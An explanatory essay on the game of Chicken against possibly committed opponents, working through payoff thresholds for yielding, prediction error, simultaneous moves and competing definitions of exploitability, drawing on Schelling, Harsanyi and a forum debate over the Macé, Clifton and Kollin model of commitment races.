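# When to yield in Chicken if the opponent may be committed: prior beliefs, exploitability and refusal

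## Chicken, committed opponents and the choice to be made

Chicken is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its name comes from a contest between two drivers who drive straight at each other. A driver who swerves loses face, a driver who holds course while the other swerves wins, and if neither swerves both may die. Biologists know the same structure as the hawk–dove game, a contest over a shared resource. Political scientists apply it to standoffs between states. For example, *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time.

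A player in Chicken may not know whether an opponent is committed to driving straight or is doing so only because they expect the player to swerve. An opponent of the second kind would swerve if they expected the player to keep going, but the player can't tell the two kinds apart by watching them drive. Swerving avoids a crash with a committed opponent, but it also hands a win to one who was counting on it, and a player known for swerving can expect to meet more opponents who count on it.

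### Payoffs and equilibria

Each player can swerve (give way) or dare (hold course). If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 0, the best possible payoff, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both dare, they crash and each gets −10. If both swerve, each gets −ε, where ε (epsilon) is between 0 and 1, so mutual swerving is worse than winning but better than yielding alone. Each cell below shows the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

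| | Opponent swerves | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | −ε, −ε | −1, 0 |
| Agent dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. Chicken has three. In one, the agent dares and the opponent swerves. The opponent would lower its payoff from −1 to −10 by daring, and the agent would lower its payoff from 0 to −ε by swerving. In another, the agent swerves and the opponent dares.

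In the remaining equilibrium both players randomise. Suppose the opponent dares with probability q. Daring then gives the agent −10q on average, and swerving gives −q − ε(1 − q). The agent has reason to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at q = ε/(9 + ε). With ε = 1/2 that is 1/19, so each player dares about 5% of the time, they crash about once in 361 games, and each expects −10/19, about −0.53. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, explains equilibrium as a condition of "no regrets" once a player has seen what the other did. That fits the random equilibrium less well than the other two, since two players who have just crashed will both wish they had swerved. In the random equilibrium, neither player can do better on average by changing its odds, given the other's odds.

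Three equilibria leave the practical matter open. The theory rules out some pairs of strategies, but it does not pick out who gives way.

### Winning by giving up the power to swerve

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) considers the tactics of bargaining in which each side concedes only because it thinks the other will not. He argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one example, which is close to Chicken, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and if the other driver realises this, she has to yield.

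The payoff table shows why this works. While both drivers can still swerve, each may hope that the other will. Once the agent has visibly lost the ability to swerve, the opponent can only choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for daring, so it swerves and the agent gets 0. The agent gains by giving up an option because the opponent could hope to win only while the agent still had it. In a phrase Schelling borrows from accident law, commitment leaves the other party with the "last clear chance" to prevent the damage.

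A commitment can be financial rather than physical. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he will not go above $16,000 is now true, and the seller can check it.

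The tactic works only if the other side knows about the commitment and is still free to react. Much of the trouble with committed opponents comes from cases in which one of these conditions fails. Schelling gives the example of people who bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer at signing, but the other side doesn't learn of it until the letter arrives. Each may therefore sign before receiving the other's letter, leaving both bound to incompatible positions. Similarly, he argues that a threat cannot deter someone who has already committed, and that a threatener who binds himself to it only makes the mutual disaster certain.

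Schelling supports all this with cases rather than measurements. He cites union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation and governments that cultivate a public opinion that permits no concessions. He also concedes that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone is using such a tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident. That is a serious gap for the opposing player. In Schelling's example, a stranger turns up at a house and demands $10, threatening to stab himself on the porch if the householder refuses. Schelling remarks that the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the householder is trying to work out what kind of man he is.

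### Types and priors

Game theory had no good way to handle that sort of guess until John Harsanyi supplied one. Modelling the players' beliefs directly leads to an endless regress, because the agent's best move depends on what it believes about the opponent, the opponent's best move depends on what it believes about the agent, and the agent must then form beliefs about the opponent's beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoids this regress by adding an imaginary lottery at the start of the game. The lottery draws each player at random from a population of different "types". A player's type is everything about it that matters to the game and that others may not know, such as its preferences, resources and information. Each player knows its own type but not the other's, and both know the odds of the lottery.

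The agent can then treat its ignorance of the opponent's type like ignorance of how cards were dealt. It assigns a probability to each type the opponent might be, works out how each type would play, and picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the opponent act. Harsanyi suggests interpreting such subjective probabilities as a player's personal estimates of unknown frequencies.

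In his construction, a player who physically cannot make a certain move is equivalent to one who could make it but would always get such a terrible payoff that they never will. A driver with no steering wheel and a driver who would rather die than swerve are therefore the same opponent for the agent's decision. The agent needs the probability p that its opponent would dare even against an agent known to refuse, but it doesn't need to know why the opponent won't swerve.

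### A game with a predictor

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) combines these pieces in a small game, as part of work on how to keep advanced AI systems from making catastrophic strategic commitments. The opponent moves first, and the agent, Alice, sees that move before making her own. She does not know whether the opponent is "normal", meaning that it predicts her policy perfectly and plays its best reply, or "crazy", meaning that it dares regardless of her policy.

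"Responsive" and "committed" are better names than "normal" and "crazy". In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a defender of the model points out that the crazy type need not be irrational. It might have preferences that make daring its best move in every case, or it might have bound itself for reasons of fairness that Alice has never considered. A critic in the same discussion calls the crazy type interchangeable with a normal opponent who committed first. Macé and colleagues also include opponents who dare by mistake or who wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. Alice's policy makes no difference to the move any of these opponents make.

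A blind committer fits neither name well. It locks in daring without looking at the particular agent it faces, because agents of that kind usually yield. The agent's plans can't change the blind committer's move in this game, but the blind committer would not have locked in daring if such agents were known for refusing to yield.

The player who moves first in Chicken would normally win. If the opponent dares first, the agent must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for daring, so it swerves. But a responsive opponent, even when it moves first, chooses its move only after predicting how the agent would answer, so the agent's plan can influence that choice. An agent that will dare whatever the opponent does is like Schelling's driver who cannot stop, and the opponent can see this commitment because it can predict the agent.

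A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible observation. Here the agent observes either a swerve or a dare and can respond with either, so there are four policies. Macé and colleagues write each policy as two letters, the first for the agent's response to a swerve and the second for its response to a dare.

| Agent's policy | Result against a responsive opponent | Result against a committed opponent |
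|---|---|---|
| Always dare (dd) | Opponent swerves: 0 | Crash: −10 |
| Dare, but swerve if dared at (ds) | Opponent dares: −1 | Agent yields: −1 |
| Always swerve (ss) | Opponent dares: −1 | Agent yields: −1 |
| Swerve, but dare if dared at (sd) | Opponent swerves: −ε | Crash: −10 |

We can rule out two of the four strategies. Swerving first and daring only against an opponent who dares is never better than always daring, and it is worse against a responsive opponent. Always swerving does no better than "dare, but swerve if dared at" against either type, and it would do worse against an opponent who swerved by accident. The remaining choice is between "always dare", which wins against responsive opponents and crashes into committed ones, and "dare, but swerve if dared at", which gives up 1 to both.

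The agent's payoffs in this table (0 for a win, −1 for yielding and −10 for a crash) are the only ones consistent with the expected utilities that Macé and colleagues state for the two surviving policies. (Their original diagram swapped the two players' payoffs, which they corrected after a reader noticed.) The responsive opponent's payoffs mirror the agent's, an assumption made for convenience that yields all four of the best replies Macé and colleagues list. Against "always dare", for instance, the opponent swerves because it gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring. Against "dare, but swerve if dared at", it dares because it gets 0 by daring and −1 by swerving. A committed opponent's payoffs do not affect the agent's calculation, because that opponent's move is already fixed. The exact size of ε does not affect the choice between the two surviving policies either, because neither ever leads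 to both sides swerving.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Suppose the opponent has dared and the agent must respond. If only this choice matters, the agent does better by swerving, which gives −1, than by daring, which gives −10. The probability p doesn't matter, because the opponent has already moved and its type can no longer affect the result.

An agent that always reasons this way will swerve whenever an opponent dares. Its policy is therefore "dare, but swerve if dared at", even if it never chose one, and a responsive opponent predicts this and dares. The agent gets −1 against every opponent it meets, even in a population where nearly all of them would have swerved for an agent that refused to swerve, although each of its acts was the best available at the time. Macé and colleagues compare this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has either put money in a box or left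 it empty, depending on its forecast of what the player will choose.

Choosing a policy means comparing whole plans before the opponent has moved. For each policy σ, the agent computes

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) · u(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the agent's payoff in outcome o, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome supposing that the agent follows σ. The policy with the highest total is ex ante optimal, which means best as judged from the prior. Macé and colleagues leave open how to read "supposing", a point on which rival decision theories disagree, but with a perfect predictor and a type that does not depend on the agent's choice, the readings they mention give the same numbers here.

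An agent that updates revises its probabilities when it sees the opponent's move, then does whatever is best by the revised ones. An updateless agent carries out the policy that was best by its prior, even when the move it has just seen makes a different act look better. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes updatelessness as deciding in advance whether an action should depend on a piece of information. Despite the name, an updateless agent can still learn that the opponent has dared, but it has decided beforehand what, if anything, that knowledge will change.

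How much an opponent's dare reveals depends on the agent's own policy. If the agent swerves whenever the opponent dares, both committed and responsive opponents dare, so seeing a dare leaves the probability of a committed opponent at its prior, p. If the agent always dares, responsive opponents swerve and only committed ones dare. Being updateless is uncomfortable in this second case, because an agent that sees a dare is certain the opponent will not give way but must still dare and take the −10. Schelling noticed that someone who makes a threat likewise has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event, and gains only from being bound to do so.

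An updateless agent will still swerve when dared at, as an updating agent would, if its prior probability p that the opponent is committed is high enough. With these payoffs, "always dare" has the higher expected payoff when p is below 1/10, and "dare, but swerve if dared at" has the higher expected payoff when p is above 1/10. When p is below 1/10, an updateless agent therefore keeps daring where an updating agent would swerve. Agents known to be updateless have the advantage in that case, which gives both sides a motive to bind themselves before learning what the other has done. Macé and colleagues call this a commitment race.

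The agent must decide how large p has to be before it should swerve, and how that threshold depends on how bad a crash would be. It must also consider whether its willingness to swerve is exploitable, since responsive opponents dare against an agent that will swerve and give way to one that will not. The hardest question is whether any value of p, however close to 1, should make it yield. In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a critic compared the swerving agent to someone who attracts threats by giving in to them. The model's defender asked in reply whether agents should then never swerve, even with an arbitrarily high prior on opponents who will dare no matter what.

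## Calculating when to swerve and when to dare

With dominated plans out of the way, the agent can refuse, which means always daring, or yield, which means daring but swerving if the opponent dares first. Refusing gives 0 against a responsive opponent and −10 against a committed one. The agent meets a committed opponent with probability p, so

U(refuse) = (1 − p) · 0 + p · (−10) = −10p.

Yielding gives −1 against either type, so U(yield) = −1. Refusing is better when −10p > −1, which means p < 1/10. Yielding is better when p > 1/10, and the agent is indifferent when p = 1/10.

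Suppose the agent meets 100 opponents, 5 of them committed. If it always refuses to yield, it wins 95 times for 0 points each and crashes 5 times for −10 each, a total of −50. If it always yields, it scores −1 each time, a total of −100. With 20 committed opponents, refusing totals −200 and yielding still totals −100. The two strategies tie at 10 committed opponents, because refusing then loses 9 more points than yielding in each of 10 encounters and 1 fewer in each of the other 90.

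### The general formula

Write W for the agent's payoff from winning, Y for yielding and C for a crash. Refusing gives (1 − p)W + pC and yielding gives Y. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = (W − Y)/(W − C).

The numerator is what the agent gains by refusing when the opponent gives way. The denominator is the difference between the agent's best payoff and its payoff from a crash. With payoffs of 0, −1 and −10, the threshold is 1/10. If the crash payoff is −100, the threshold falls to 1/100, and if it is −2, the threshold rises to 1/2. Adding a constant to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold, so the agent only has to judge how bad yielding is relative to crashing. If a crash is no worse for the agent than yielding, p* is 1 or more and the agent should never yield, which makes it a committed opponent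 for the other player.

Bargaining theory calls this ratio the "risk limit", the highest probability of breakdown that a player would accept rather than concede. In some models, the player with the lower limit makes the next concession. That rule doesn't determine who should swerve here, because the payoffs are symmetric and both players have a limit of 1/10.

*Brinkmanship*, a textbook chapter on the Cuban missile crisis, works through the same calculation with other numbers. The United States must decide whether to threaten the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba. Its payoff is 1 if the Soviets withdraw, −2 if it lets the missiles stay and −10 if there is a war. "Soft" Soviets would rather withdraw than fight (−4 against −8). "Hard-line" Soviets have these two payoffs reversed, so they defy any threat. By the formula, the threat is worth making only if the probability that the Soviets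 are hard-line is below (1 + 2)/(1 + 10) = 3/11, or about 0.27. The chapter treats President Kennedy's remark that the chance of the blockade leading to war was "between one out of three and even" as his estimate of that probability. The whole range is above 0.27, so on these payoffs an outright threat of war was too dangerous to make. However, the chapter calls the payoffs "very rough guesswork", and if war scores −4 instead of −10, the threshold rises to 3/5 and the threat becomes worth making.

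A low threshold also helps an opponent who wants to look committed. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes a similar game, in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener punishes or accepts. It lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. When a crash is ten times as bad as yielding, a bluffer only needs the agent to put the chance that the commitment is real at a little over one in ten.

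### What the agent sees when the opponent dares

An agent that optimises only after seeing the dare will swerve, so every responsive opponent dares at it. How much any agent can infer from a dare follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let r be the probability that a responsive opponent dares against this particular agent. Committed opponents always dare, so

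P(committed, given a dare) = p / (p + (1 − p)r).

For a yielding agent, r is 1, so the probability that a daring opponent is committed stays at p. For an agent known to refuse, r is 0, so the probability rises to 1, even if only one opponent in a thousand is committed. A swerve shows for certain that the opponent is responsive.

The refuser's record therefore looks very bad if one examines only the encounters where it faced a hard choice. Each of them ended in a crash, and swerving would have saved 9 points each time. The refuser gains only when the opponent swerves first, which leaves it nothing difficult to decide. An observer who reviewed only the crashes would conclude that the policy was a mistake even at p = 0.01, where refusing loses an average of 0.1 per encounter and yielding loses 1.

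All of this depends on responsive opponents giving way to a refuser. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) offers a little evidence from simulations of learning programs. When two simple learners play Chicken, one ends up always daring and the other always swerving. A program that accounts for how its opponent learns can sometimes determine which one ends up swerving. In two examples, one learner dares most of the time and leads its opponent to swerve almost always. The paper describes moving towards unconditional daring as a promising strategy for such a learner, since it forces the other to swerve or take the worst payoff. Because these opponents were built to adapt, the result supports the 0 that a refuser gets against responsive opponents but doesn't show how many opponents are responsive.

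### When the opponent can predict wrongly

Perfect prediction is a strong assumption, and refusing depends on it more than yielding does. Suppose a responsive opponent predicts the agent's policy correctly with probability a, and otherwise mistakes a refuser for a yielder or vice versa. It then plays its best reply to its prediction.

A refuser now crashes into responsive opponents who misread it as well as into committed ones:

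U(refuse) = −10p − 10(1 − p)(1 − a).

A yielder does slightly better than before. An opponent who mistakes it for a refuser swerves, and the agent then dares and wins:

U(yield) = −p − a(1 − p).

Refusing is better when the first is greater than the second, which simplifies to

9p < (1 − p)(11a − 10).

Solving for p gives a threshold of (11a − 10)/(11a − 1).

| Accuracy of prediction (a) | Refuse only if p is below |
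|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.92 | 0.013 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) or less | never |

A 5% error rate halves the threshold. At an accuracy of 10/11 the threshold reaches zero, and below that refusing is the worse policy even if no opponent is committed, because misreadings alone cause too many crashes. For other payoffs, the cut-off accuracy is 1/(1 + p*), where p* is the threshold under perfect prediction. If a crash has a payoff of −100, responsive opponents must predict correctly more than 99% of the time before refusing can be the better policy.

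Errors also make a dare weaker evidence that the opponent is committed. For a refuser with a = 0.95 and p = 0.04, 40 out of 1,000 opponents are committed and dare, and 48 of the 960 responsive ones dare because they have misread the agent. The probability that an opponent who dares is committed is therefore 40/88, or about 45%. More than half of this agent's crashes are with opponents who would have swerved if they had understood it. Refusing is still slightly better on average (−0.88 against about −0.95), but the agent would gain a good deal by making its policy easier to read.

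Macé and colleagues instead count opponents who dare by mistake as committed. This is exact only if responsive opponents sometimes mistake a refuser for a yielder but never a yielder for a refuser. The agent can then add the mistaken opponents to the committed ones and compare the total with 1/10. If 5% of responsive opponents make this mistake, the threshold for p is about 0.053. With errors in both directions it is 0.048, because yielders sometimes gain from being mistaken for refusers. The difference is small because a yielder gains only 1 point from being mistaken for a refuser, while a refuser loses 10 from being mistaken for a yielder.

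A sensible opponent may also disregard its own prediction. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that when one player moves first and the other sees that move imperfectly, even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. The reason is clearest when the opponent is already sure that agents like this one yield. If it predicts that this agent will refuse, it attributes the prediction to error and dares anyway, so an agent that foresees this has no reason to refuse.

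Suppose a share g of agents refuse to yield, and the opponent's forecast is right 95% of the time. Swerving gives the opponent −1 against either kind of agent, while daring gives it 0 against a yielder and −10 against a refuser. So it should swerve if it thinks the chance of facing a refuser is above 1/10. A forecast of refusal multiplies the odds that the agent is a refuser by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the opponent will swerve after that forecast unless g is below about 1/172. If g is above about 68%, the opponent should swerve even when it forecasts that the agent will yield. Between these limits, it swerves when it forecasts refusal and dares when it forecasts yielding, as the table assumes.

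Bagwell's conclusion is too strong for Chicken. The outcome in which the agent dares and the opponent swerves is an equilibrium even when neither can observe the other at all, so noise can't remove it. Noise instead lets the opposite equilibrium, in which the agent swerves, survive as well. A published reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, shows that his general claim depends on excluding random strategies. If players can randomise and the noise is small, the game he analysed always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality, in which the behaviour of experienced players did not bear out his prediction. Small errors therefore do not seem to destroy the value of a visible commitment. But the agent should take a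 to be the proportion of responsive opponents who actually swerve when it refuses, because an opponent who reads the agent correctly and disregards the reading is as dangerous as one who misreads it.

### When both sides move at once

Now suppose that neither side sees or predicts the other. The agent's policy can no longer influence the opponent, so the only thing that matters is the total probability that the opponent dares, for whatever reason. Call this d. By the same comparison that fixed the odds in the random equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, daring is better only if

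d < ε/(9 + ε).

With ε = 1/2, each side gets −1/2 if both swerve, and the threshold for d is 1/19, or about 0.053. This test is stricter than p < 1/10 because the threshold is lower and because d includes responsive opponents who happen to dare as well as committed ones. The threshold is lower because a player loses less when both swerve than when yielding alone.

An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has two types of player. A "normal" player gets 100 for holding course while the other swerves, 85 for swerving and 0 for an injury. A "reckless" player gets 100 for holding course while the other swerves, 50 for an injury and 0 for swerving, and so never swerves. A normal player should hold course only if the total chance that the opponent will do so is below 15%. If more than 15% of opponents are reckless, every normal player should swerve, whatever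 other normal players do.

When the share of committed players is below such a limit, ordinary players offset them by daring less often. Suppose a fraction p of the population is committed and everyone else dares with probability x. Ordinary players will randomise only if daring and swerving are equally good for them, which requires the overall probability of daring, p + (1 − p)x, to equal 1/19. So x = (1/19 − p)/(1 − p).

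| Committed share (p) | Ordinary players who dare | All players who dare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 4% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% |

As committed players become more common, ordinary players dare less, so the overall rate of daring stays at 1/19 until the committed share, p, passes 1/19. Above that, no ordinary player dares and the overall rate equals p. Like the thresholds for imperfect prediction, these numbers are derived from the payoffs and describe players who have settled into equilibrium, which real players may be slow to do.

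### Daring is not the same as being committed

The easiest mistake in this calculation is to use the observed frequency of daring as p. Suppose an agent has always yielded to opponents who predict it perfectly. All of them have dared, so the frequency is 100%. If the agent sets p = 1, it expects −10 from refusing, so it keeps yielding and its opponents keep daring, which seems to confirm the estimate. But perhaps only 1% of those opponents were committed, in which case refusing would have lost the agent an average of 0.1 per encounter instead of 1.

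With simultaneous moves the error is harder to spot, because the frequency looks reasonable. In the table above, 5.3% of players dare whether the committed share is zero or 5%, so someone who counted dares could not tell these populations apart. A model in Dixit and colleagues leads to a similar gap between the share of players who dare and the share who would never concede. Its players differ in how much a crash would harm them, and each knows only their own harm, h. Take a single simultaneous round in which winning is worth 1, losing −1, mutual concession 0 and a crash −h, with h spread evenly over the population from 0 to 100. Players with h below 1 never concede, because a crash would be less bad for them than losing, and they make up 1% of the population. But in equilibrium everyone with h below 10 dares, which is ten times as many people as would dare against a known refuser. If a tenth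 of opponents dare, a player with h = 10 gets −0.1 by conceding and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 by daring, so players with lower h dare and players with higher h concede.

Kennedy's estimate has the same problem. His figure was for the chance that the blockade would lead to war, and *Brinkmanship* itself describes several ways that could have happened without hard-liners in Moscow. For example, the crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The probability of war from any cause matters for deciding whether to impose a blockade, but it is higher than the probability that the Soviet leaders would never have backed down.

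It is also a mistake to use p in place of the total frequency of daring when both sides move at once, because p is too low. If 1% of opponents are committed and a tenth of the rest also dare, the total is about 11%, and the agent should swerve even though p is far below either threshold. When opponents predict the agent, it needs p and their error rate. A count of dares gives p directly only if the agent refuses to yield and every responsive opponent knows this and swerves.

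## Judging whether willingness to swerve is exploitable

If 30 of every 100 opponents are committed (p = 0.3), the agent does better on average by yielding. But it then also gives up a point to each of the 70 responsive opponents, who would have swerved for an agent that refused. Critics object that such an agent is exploitable, but this is true under only some reasonable definitions of "exploitable".

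### Exploitability in zero-sum games

The word has an exact meaning in zero-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses. Every such game with a finite number of moves has a value, v. The agent has a strategy, possibly a random one, that gets it at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that stops the agent from getting more. The exploitability of a strategy σ is how far the agent falls short of v against an opponent who knows σ and plays the best reply:

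exploitability(σ) = v − min u(σ, τ),

where u is the agent's average payoff and the minimum is over all the opponent's strategies τ.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. The game's value is 0, because an agent that randomly shows heads half the time breaks even against anyone. If the agent shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this will always show tails. The agent then averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so its exploitability is 0.2.

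Even in this game, a player who knows enough about its opponents can do better with an exploitable strategy than with an unexploitable one. Suppose 70% of opponents always show heads, and the other 30% know the agent's strategy and play the best reply. An agent that always shows heads averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, although its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. The unexploitable agent averages 0.

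### Why Chicken needs another definition

The formula doesn't apply to Chicken because Chicken has no single value. Its three equilibria give the agent 0, −1 and (with ε = 1/2) about −0.53, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one of them as the standard for measuring a shortfall.

One possible substitute for v is the most that the agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In Chicken this is −1, which yielding guarantees. By this standard, yielding has an exploitability of 0 and refusing has an exploitability of 9, because an opponent who always dares can reduce a refuser's payoff to −10. But that opponent also gets −10, when it could have had −1 by swerving, so it harms the refuser without taking advantage of it.

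In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply is also the worst one for the agent. In Chicken, the two can differ. The best reply to a refuser is to swerve, which gives the refuser 0, and the most harmful reply is to dare, which gives it −10. If opponents play their best reply, yielding gets −1 and refusing gets 0, which reverses the worst-case ranking. Neither calculation uses p, so neither can settle what an agent should do when it might meet either type.

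### Three tests at p = 0.3

Three narrower tests avoid these problems. A policy fails the **loss test** if some other policy would do better against responsive opponents alone. Yielding gets −1 against them and refusing gets 0, the best payoff in the game, so yielding fails and refusing passes. Macé and colleagues define exploitability using this kind of comparison, but only for opponents whose moves make the agent aware of a new possibility.

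A policy fails the **incentive test** if it makes daring the better choice for an opponent who would otherwise swerve. An opponent who responds to the policy will dare against a yielder and swerve against a refuser, so yielding fails the test and refusing passes. Committed opponents dare either way, so they don't affect the result.

A policy fails the **expected-utility test** if another policy has a higher expected payoff by the agent's prior. At p = 0.3, yielding gives −1 and refusing gives −3. Refusing fails, and yielding passes as long as these are the only two policies available. (A policy of yielding some of the time might beat both.)

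| Test | Yield | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss test | Fails: gets −1 where refusing gets 0 | Passes: gets 0 |
| Incentive test | Fails: opponent gets 0 by daring, −1 by swerving | Passes: opponent gets −10 by daring, −1 by swerving |
| Expected-utility test at p = 0.3 | Passes: −1 | Fails: −3 |

The loss and incentive tests give the same results for every value of p, but the result of the expected-utility test changes at p = 1/10. Below 1/10, yielding fails all three tests. The dispute is about what to do above 1/10, where yielding has the higher expected payoff but also rewards opponents for daring.

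The loss and incentive tests can also give different results. An agent that swerves first but dares if the opponent dares gives responsive opponents no reason to dare. They swerve, and the agent gets −ε when it could have had 0. It fails the loss test because it missed a chance to win, but its opponents haven't exploited it.

If opponents make mistakes, yielding can instead pass the loss test and fail the incentive test. Suppose responsive opponents predict the agent correctly 90% of the time. Refusing averages −1 against them, because one in ten crashes into the agent. Yielding averages −0.9, because one in ten swerves by mistake. Yielding therefore loses less than refusing, but the opponents who predict correctly still dare because the agent yields.

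An opponent exploits the agent, in the ordinary sense, if the opponent dares because the agent's policy makes daring worthwhile, and the agent does worse against such opponents than it would have under another policy. Yielding to perfect predictors meets both conditions, so it is exploitable at p = 0.3, even though it is the better of the two policies.

Over 100 encounters at p = 0.3, a yielder loses 70 points to responsive opponents and 30 to committed ones, while a refuser loses nothing to responsive opponents and 300 points to committed ones. Yielding therefore loses 70 points to exploitation but avoids 270 points in crash losses. At the threshold of p = 1/10, the two amounts would be equal.

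An agent that could reliably recognise committed opponents would yield only to them and lose 30 points over the same 100 encounters. A yielder loses 70 points to exploitation, so it should give up at most 70 points for a way to tell the two types apart.

### Whether the agent would have wanted to give in all along

In the discussion under the post by Macé and colleagues, one of them argued that this kind of exploitability isn't objectionable. An agent that knew from the start that some opponents might be committed would have wanted to swerve, and other opponents would have wanted to take advantage of that. On this view, the agent is no worse off than if it had known everything from the start.

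Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on commitment races that the post quotes, asked how this was "less objectionable than regular ol' exploitability". In his example, someone threatens you because they have found out that you give in to threats. You give in, and wish you had never been born. But like the agent in Chicken, you would have wanted to give in if you had known from the beginning that the threat was coming. If that excuses the agent, it seems to excuse anyone who gives in to a threat.

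The author replied that the claim was about what the agent would have wanted if it had known that committed opponents were possible, not if it had been sure that its opponent would dare. Given how likely committed opponents were, the author claimed, an agent that knew they were possible would have wanted to swerve.

The first claim would justify yielding even when yielding is a mistake. At p = 0.02, a yielder is right that every opponent it meets will dare and that swerving is better than crashing, but 98 in 100 dare only because it yields. At p = 0.3, the agent can justify yielding without assuming that every opponent who dares is committed, because yielding is still better even when the agent counts all 70 in 100 responsive opponents as wins it gave up.

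The answer to Kokotajlo's question is that someone who gives in to threats has made a mistake if and only if refusing would have been better by their own prior. His example doesn't give the probability p that the threatener would have gone ahead anyway, so we can't tell whether giving in was a mistake. Most people probably imagine that a victim known for refusing would never have been threatened, which means they assume a low p.

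In life, as in the example, someone known for giving in may receive threats that nobody would otherwise have made, whereas the agent in the game meets the same opponents whatever its policy is. The agent can account for this in the expected-utility test by counting the extra encounters. Suppose a refuser would have 100 encounters at p = 0.3, and a yielder would have the same 100 plus k more with responsive opponents who would have left a refuser alone. The refuser loses 300 points and the yielder loses 100 + k, so yielding does better as long as it attracts fewer than 200 extra challengers.

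In general, yielding is better as long as it attracts fewer than 10p − 1 extra challengers per original encounter. At p = 0.3 the limit is 2. At p = 0.12 it is only 0.2, so 20 extra challengers per 100 encounters would cancel the advantage. An agent only slightly above the threshold therefore has good reason to worry about its reputation, while one far above it can attract many extra challengers and still do better by yielding. Neither side of the exchange estimated how many extra challengers a yielder would attract.

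Kokotajlo and the author agreed that the yielding agent is exploitable, but disagreed about whether that is a reason to change the policy. The author asked Kokotajlo whether he objected to swerving even when the agent knows about committed opponents from the start, or only when it learns about them partway through the game. Much of what Kokotajlo had written concerned the second case, because an opponent can then change the agent's mind by deliberately doing something it had never considered. An agent that has always known about both types and has a sound estimate of p cannot be manipulated this way, though it still loses a point to each responsive opponent.

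### Whether a revocable commitment gives up value

A commenter called Dagon made a different objection to the same post, arguing that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual version of Chicken. If Alice believes, at odds of more than 1000 to 1, that she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring. If she can revoke that commitment and her opponent commits in the meantime, she will be better off swerving, but she will do worse than if the opponent had known she couldn't back down. Dagon argued that revoking could make sense only if the opponent might be irrational, and considered that a huge change to the problem.

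The author who replied did not accept that the agent gives up *expected* value, since the agent does what would have been best by the prior it should have had at the start. But the author conceded that, with some probability, the agent gives up value to exploiters.

Dagon and the author disagree less than they seem to, because each is right about a different case. In the game with a predictor, an agent that can revoke its commitment to dare in effect yields instead of refusing. This changes its expected payoff by 10p − 1, where p is the probability that the opponent is committed. At odds of 1000 to 1 against a committed opponent, being able to revoke lowers the expected payoff by about 0.99 per encounter, as Dagon's position implies. At p = 0.3 it raises the expected payoff by 2, which supports the author. Even at p = 0.3 the agent does worse against responsive opponents, so it "gives up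 value" only if the phrase refers to those encounters and not to expected payoff overall.

Dagon also said that if the opponent might be irrational, Alice should maximise expected value using her current estimate of the mix of opponents. An agent that followed this advice with p fixed at 0.3 would yield rather than refuse, as the author recommends, so this part of the dispute is about wording.

Another part of the disagreement is factual. Dagon complained that the agent had given "too much weight" to the committed opponent, and the author replied that it wasn't clear what "too much" meant. One natural reading is that committed opponents are much rarer than the agent believes. If the agent thinks p is 0.3 when it is really 0.02, it yields and ends up 0.8 worse off per encounter than if it had refused. If it thinks p is 0.02 when it is really 0.3, it refuses and ends up 2 worse off than if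 it had yielded. Overestimating p can never leave it more than 1 worse off per encounter, because a yielder loses at most 1, while underestimating p can leave it up to 9 worse off. Overestimating p still isn't safe, because small losses in every encounter can add up to more than occasional large ones. Dagon also said that the model was missing the actual proportions of the two types, which is a fair criticism, since Macé and colleagues take the prior as an input and do not try to estimate it.

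Dagon also raised the possibility that a responsive opponent might see the agent as committed even if the agent would back down against a committed opponent. That would be ideal for the agent, which would win against responsive opponents and lose only 1 to committed ones, averaging −0.3 at p = 0.3. But a perfect predictor would not make this mistake. Unless the agent can tell the two types apart when they dare, a responsive opponent would predict that an agent that backs down against committed opponents will also back down against it.

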